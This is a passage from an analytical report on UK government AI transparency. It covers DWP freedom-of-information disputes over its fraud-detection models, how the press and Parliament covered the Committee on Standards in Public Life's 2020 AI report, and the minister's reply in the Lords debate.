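Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at Big Brother Watch, asked for the DWP's assessments of the data-protection risks of any machine learning in its risk and intelligence service. In May 2022 the department confirmed that it held the assessments but refused to release them, saying disclosure would make its response to fraud less effective (First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*). It later offered redacted copies. The Information Commissioner upheld its decision to withhold the rest, and Hurfurt appealed to the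 First-tier Tribunal (Local Government Lawyer's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*).

The department did less well in a second case, about the transparency standard itself. Someone had asked which AI tools the department planned to record on the ATRS, and it relied on an exemption for information that a public body intends to publish later. In September 2025 the Commissioner rejected this argument and gave the DWP 30 days to release the list, except for tools already made public (ICO's *Decision notice* (2025)).

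A third case falls between withholding information and not having it to hand. It concerned the algorithm the DWP used to decide when to tell people on older benefits to move to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2026 a tribunal found that the department held more information than the Information Commissioner had accepted, but that retrieving it would exceed the cost limit for FOI requests, which left the person asking little better off than if the information had not existed (Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*).

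The government has serious reasons for withholding some details. Its ATRS guidance allows public bodies to withhold information that might endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or let people "game" a process. For example, a fraudster who knew which facts made a claim look suspicious could avoid them. The Committee accepted in 2020 that such concerns could sometimes justify withholding an explanation.

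Critics reply that the DWP stretches this reasoning much too far. Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that the department used the threat of fraud "as a get-out-of-jail-free card to operate in secret". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that the DWP had "rarely been proactive" in publishing information about its fraud models, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. After years of campaigning, the department released operational details of one model, but heavily redacted them. Foxglove argued in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that without independent scrutiny any bias against vulnerable people would stay hidden. A University of Edinburgh study of 51 FOI requests, summarised in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, found that the DWP's disclosures were inconsistent and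 that journalists and charities had uncovered much of the detail.

The government's argument is strongest for the exact signs that make a model flag a claim and weakest for the names and purposes of the tools. The DWP was planning to publish its list of tools, so it can hardly have thought that the list would help fraudsters. The risk assessments are harder to judge because they may contain both kinds of information. Redacting them is reasonable if it removes only what a fraudster could use.

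The dispute continued in late 2026. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" allows for a model that selects claims for staff to check. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. The October answer may well have been accurate, but a claimant who read it would not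 have learned that software might soon help the DWP decide which claims to review.

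## How the press and Parliament reported the remarks

Trade and legal publications provided most of the news coverage of the launch, and they tended to lead with whatever concerned their own readers. Searches found no news report of it from BBC News, *The Guardian*, *The Times* or *The Telegraph*, although the BBC interviewed Evans on *Today* and *The Times* ran an article by him.

### What each outlet led with

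The London *Evening Standard* led with the risk of discrimination and called Evans a "former MI5 boss". It also reported his defence of the government's decision, two weeks earlier, to let the Chinese company Huawei supply part of Britain's 5G networks. The decision was unrelated to the Committee's inquiry, but a former head of MI5 defending it was newsworthy. FutureScot, a trade publication, mentioned his MI5 career only in passing.

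Reports most often led with the public sector's lack of openness about AI. This point came first in Computing's *Public sector lacks transparency in the use of AI, warns official report*, Workplace Insight's *Public sector must be more open on AI, says watchdog* and Research Professional News' *Report finds public sector organisations are not ‘sufficiently transparent about their use*. Three days after the launch, Global Government Forum began with the "urgent need" for regulation, then turned to openness under the subheading "Hidden intelligence". That subheading was the closest any of these outlets came to suggesting concealment, which Evans had not alleged.

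*Computer Weekly*, whose readers buy and run computer systems, put accountability in its headline and ethics in procurement just below. McGauran (2020), writing for council staff in *Council leadership needs to have oversight of the entire AI system*, drew on another article Evans wrote for the launch, published in the local government magazine *The MJ*. In that article, Evans told council leaders that they had to provide "proper accountability" for AI and that their staff could not take a "computer says no" approach.

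The London Economic, a general news site, led with a complaint from the trade union Unite. In *Report on AI in public sector ‘forgets about humans’*, Mellor (2020) quoted Unite's Sharon Graham, who found it "astounding" that the Committee had not considered the risk to public sector workers' livelihoods. Unite was right that the Committee had not examined job losses, but the Committee's remit was ethical standards, not employment. Graham's criticism applies more to the government's plans for AI than to anything Evans said.

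### How far outlets relied on the press statement

Several outlets mostly reprinted the press statement. FutureScot ran it almost in full, and Innovation News Network opened with the same quotation from Evans. The University of Birmingham also reproduced most of it, but added evidence from its professor Karen Yeung, who had told the Committee that public bodies should not "cobble together" an implied legal basis for such intrusive technology.

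The legal press relied on official text nearly as heavily. Local Government Lawyer combined long quotations from the statement with all 15 recommendations. SCL's *AI use in the public sector* (2020), written for technology lawyers, closely paraphrased the official summary and did not quote Evans. The law firm Wiggin based *Committee on Standards in Public Life publishes its report on artificial intelligence* almost entirely on the statement. The statement named Evans as "Jonathan Evans", without his title, and Wiggin called him "Mr Evans" throughout. Inside Privacy, another law firm's blog, instead wrote its own summary with companies that sell AI to the public sector in mind.

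This reliance affected what readers learned. The press statement left out the word "failing" but included Evans's view that explainable AI was a realistic goal, and the articles based on it did the same:

| Outlet | Main material | Government "failing" on openness | Explainable AI realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Executive summary | Yes | Yes |
| Workplace Insight | Evans's blog post, press statement | Yes | Yes |
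| Global Government Forum | Report, *Times* article | Yes | No |
| Computer Weekly | Report, *Today* interview | Yes | No |
| Local Government Lawyer | Press statement, recommendations | No | Yes |
| FutureScot | Press statement | No | Yes |
| Wiggin | Press statement | No | Yes |
| University of Birmingham | Press statement | No | Yes |
| SCL | Official summary, recommendations | No | No |
| McGauran | *The MJ* article, report | No | No |
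| Mellor | Unite's comments, report | No | No |

All four outlets that reported the charge drew on the report itself, Evans's own articles or the radio interview, rather than on the press statement alone. The other seven reported at most that public bodies were not transparent enough.

### Errors in the coverage

The most misleading error was in Computer Weekly, which reported that 69% of adults were comfortable with AI decision-making if a human made the final decision. The 69% had told Deltapoll that this would make them *more* comfortable. Computer Weekly therefore presented a finding about which safeguards help as one about majority approval. Someone who strongly objects to AI in prisons might object a little less if an official made the final decision, and would count towards the 69% while still being uncomfortable.

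The same article said the Committee wanted government to "establish a Centre for Data Ethics", but the CDEI already existed and had given evidence to the inquiry. Evans contributed to the confusion by writing in his foreword that government "should establish the CDEI as a centre for regulatory assurance", by which he meant giving the existing body a new role.

Computer Weekly also presented comments by Bill Mitchell, director of policy at BCS, the professional body for IT, as a response to the report. Mitchell's main point was the computing rule "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a system that learns from bad examples will make bad inferences. This passage matches almost word for word the written evidence from BCS that the Committee had printed in the report. BCS may well have reissued it as a press comment, but the Committee had considered it before reaching its conclusions, so it cannot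 count as independent support for them. Mitchell's other comment, on the value of diverse teams, also mostly relayed what contributors had told the Committee.

The remaining errors matter less. Computing credited Evans with three sentences from the executive summary, though it correctly attributed the charge of failure to the review. Research Professional News dropped "too" from the quotation "too difficult to find out". On Global Government Forum's page, the caption under Evans's photograph describes him criticising a Commons vote to halt an MP's suspension for paid lobbying. That vote took place in November 2021, so the caption belongs to a later story.

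### What the coverage left out

None of the 11 articles in the table reported Evans's claim that high standards should speed up the adoption of AI. The closest they came was a line from the press statement about standards helping to "realise the huge potential benefits" of the technology, which concerns how much good AI does rather than how soon it is adopted. Workplace Insight quoted at length from the blog post in which Evans made the claim, but left the claim out. It also quoted an AI company's chief executive on the carbon footprint of large datasets. The claim was one of the weaker parts of Evans's case, but omitting it made him seem more wary of AI than he was.

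Only Computing reported that fears of black-box AI "may be overstated", though six outlets, including Computing, reported the Committee's more optimistic point that explainable AI was attainable. Only Workplace Insight reported anything like Evans's statement that he sought no change in the law. Most of the others repeated his call for regulation, so their readers could easily have assumed that he wanted new legislation.

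The outlets also left out the Committee's finding that the public sector was using little AI so far, though McGauran did mention the obstacles to wider adoption. This omission was more serious because readers told only that nobody could find out where government used AI might have pictured a large hidden network of systems, when the Committee had mostly seen pilots and prototypes.

### Labour's response

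Chi Onwurah, Labour's shadow digital minister, responded to the report in a statement on her website, *Government "driving blind" on public sector AI* (2020). She said the report confirmed that "the Conservative Government is failing on openness and transparency" and that ministers had "no control over who is in the AI driving seat". Computer Weekly quoted much of the statement but not the driving metaphor.

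The Committee's findings supported Onwurah's claim about openness, although the Committee had criticised public bodies in general, including many councils and police forces that Conservative ministers did not run. Her claim about control went further than the evidence. The Committee had found that nobody knew everywhere AI was in use, but a department may supervise its own system well without telling anyone else about it. The Committee had said it was too early to judge accountability.

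Onwurah also proposed a stricter remedy than Evans did. She recalled telling Parliament the year before that government should accept no more algorithms in decision-making without further regulation. Evans had also asked for "enforceable regulation", a phrase she borrowed, but he never proposed delaying new systems until it was in place.

### The Lords debate of 12 February 2020

Two days after the launch, the House of Lords debated the use of algorithms in the public sector for almost an hour and a half. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords' select committee on AI, opened the debate. According to Hansard (2020), he read out part of Evans's press statement, including the sentence about insufficient transparency. The statement's mild wording therefore shaped the debate as well as the press coverage, and no speaker raised the word "failing" with the minister.

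Clement-Jones quoted Evans to support a more radical case. Unlike Evans, he thought data-protection law gave too little protection, because few important decisions are automated enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. He wanted the law to cover systems that merely assist an official. He also asked for a register of algorithms, which the Committee had declined to recommend, and for a minister to take responsibility for standards. As an example of poor openness, he cited a case Evans had not used, in which ministers commissioned a review of how government could adopt AI and then released only a heavily redacted version.

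Lord Stunell, a Liberal Democrat member of the Committee, gave the fullest account of the report. He said officials must keep responsibility for final decisions and that "the computer says no" was never an acceptable answer, much as Evans had told council leaders. He was more balanced than the press on explainable AI. He said some commercial systems could not explain their decisions, but public bodies could do a lot about this through their buying power. He also reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had directly supported the recommendation that it write guidance on AI, and hoped the minister had that guidance in hand.

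Both Conservative and Labour peers supported the report, so Onwurah's partisan reading seems too narrow. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, backed everything in it. Baroness Rock, another Conservative and a board member of the CDEI, said there was too little transparency and central knowledge about where public bodies used high-stakes algorithms, and this undermined public trust. Lord Browne, from Labour, wanted openness to be "required and not just permitted", a stronger demand than the Committee's call for guidelines.

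Lord Wallace, a Liberal Democrat, cited research that raised a difficulty for Evans's argument about trust. The polling company MORI had found, in work for the CDEI, that the public knew very little about the use of AI and grew more sceptical as they learned more. Wallace still favoured transparency, partly because he feared a tabloid campaign against AI like the one against the MMR vaccine. But if the research was right, greater openness could well reduce confidence at first, and Evans had not warned ministers about this.

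Peers also made mistakes. Clement-Jones said, citing *The Guardian*, that about 140 of 408 councils used privately developed algorithmic tools to assess risk. Holmes later described this as over a third of councils "already deploying AI", although some of those tools may have been quite simple. Lord Griffiths, for Labour, said that the CDEI "still has not happened", after two members of its board had spoken in the same debate. He may have meant that it had no statutory powers yet, which was true.

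### The minister's answer

Baroness Barran, a junior minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, had about 12 minutes to answer 12 speakers. She said the government had noted the Committee's recommendations and would respond "in due course". Her list of those recommendations is nearly identical to Clement-Jones's, so they probably both worked from the same summary.

Hansard shows that she gave specific answers on several points:

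- **Ethical principles:** the government was considering a single web page to direct officials to the right framework, and was updating its Data Ethics Framework.
- **Procurement:** the Office for AI was testing draft guidelines with four or five major departments.
- **The CDEI:** ministers welcomed the Committee's endorsement and were discussing what statutory powers the centre would need.
- **Bias:** the CDEI was due to report in March on policing, financial services, recruitment and local government.

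Barran was much vaguer about disclosure. Asked about a duty on public bodies to declare the algorithms they used, she said only that "we hope" the CDEI would look into it. She neither accepted nor denied that the public sector was not transparent enough, and she did not explain the redactions to the adoption review. She said equality law applied to algorithms as it did in any other context, which was correct but did not address the Committee's complaint that public bodies did not know how to apply it.

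Barran's answer was understandable, because the report was two days old and a minister could hardly have committed several departments to 15 recommendations in that time. She said she would write to peers about points she could not cover. Her hope about the CDEI had some basis, since Rock had just told the House that the centre would propose work on transparency standards in its new programme from April. But Barran set no date for a full response, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport did not publish one until 19 May 2021.
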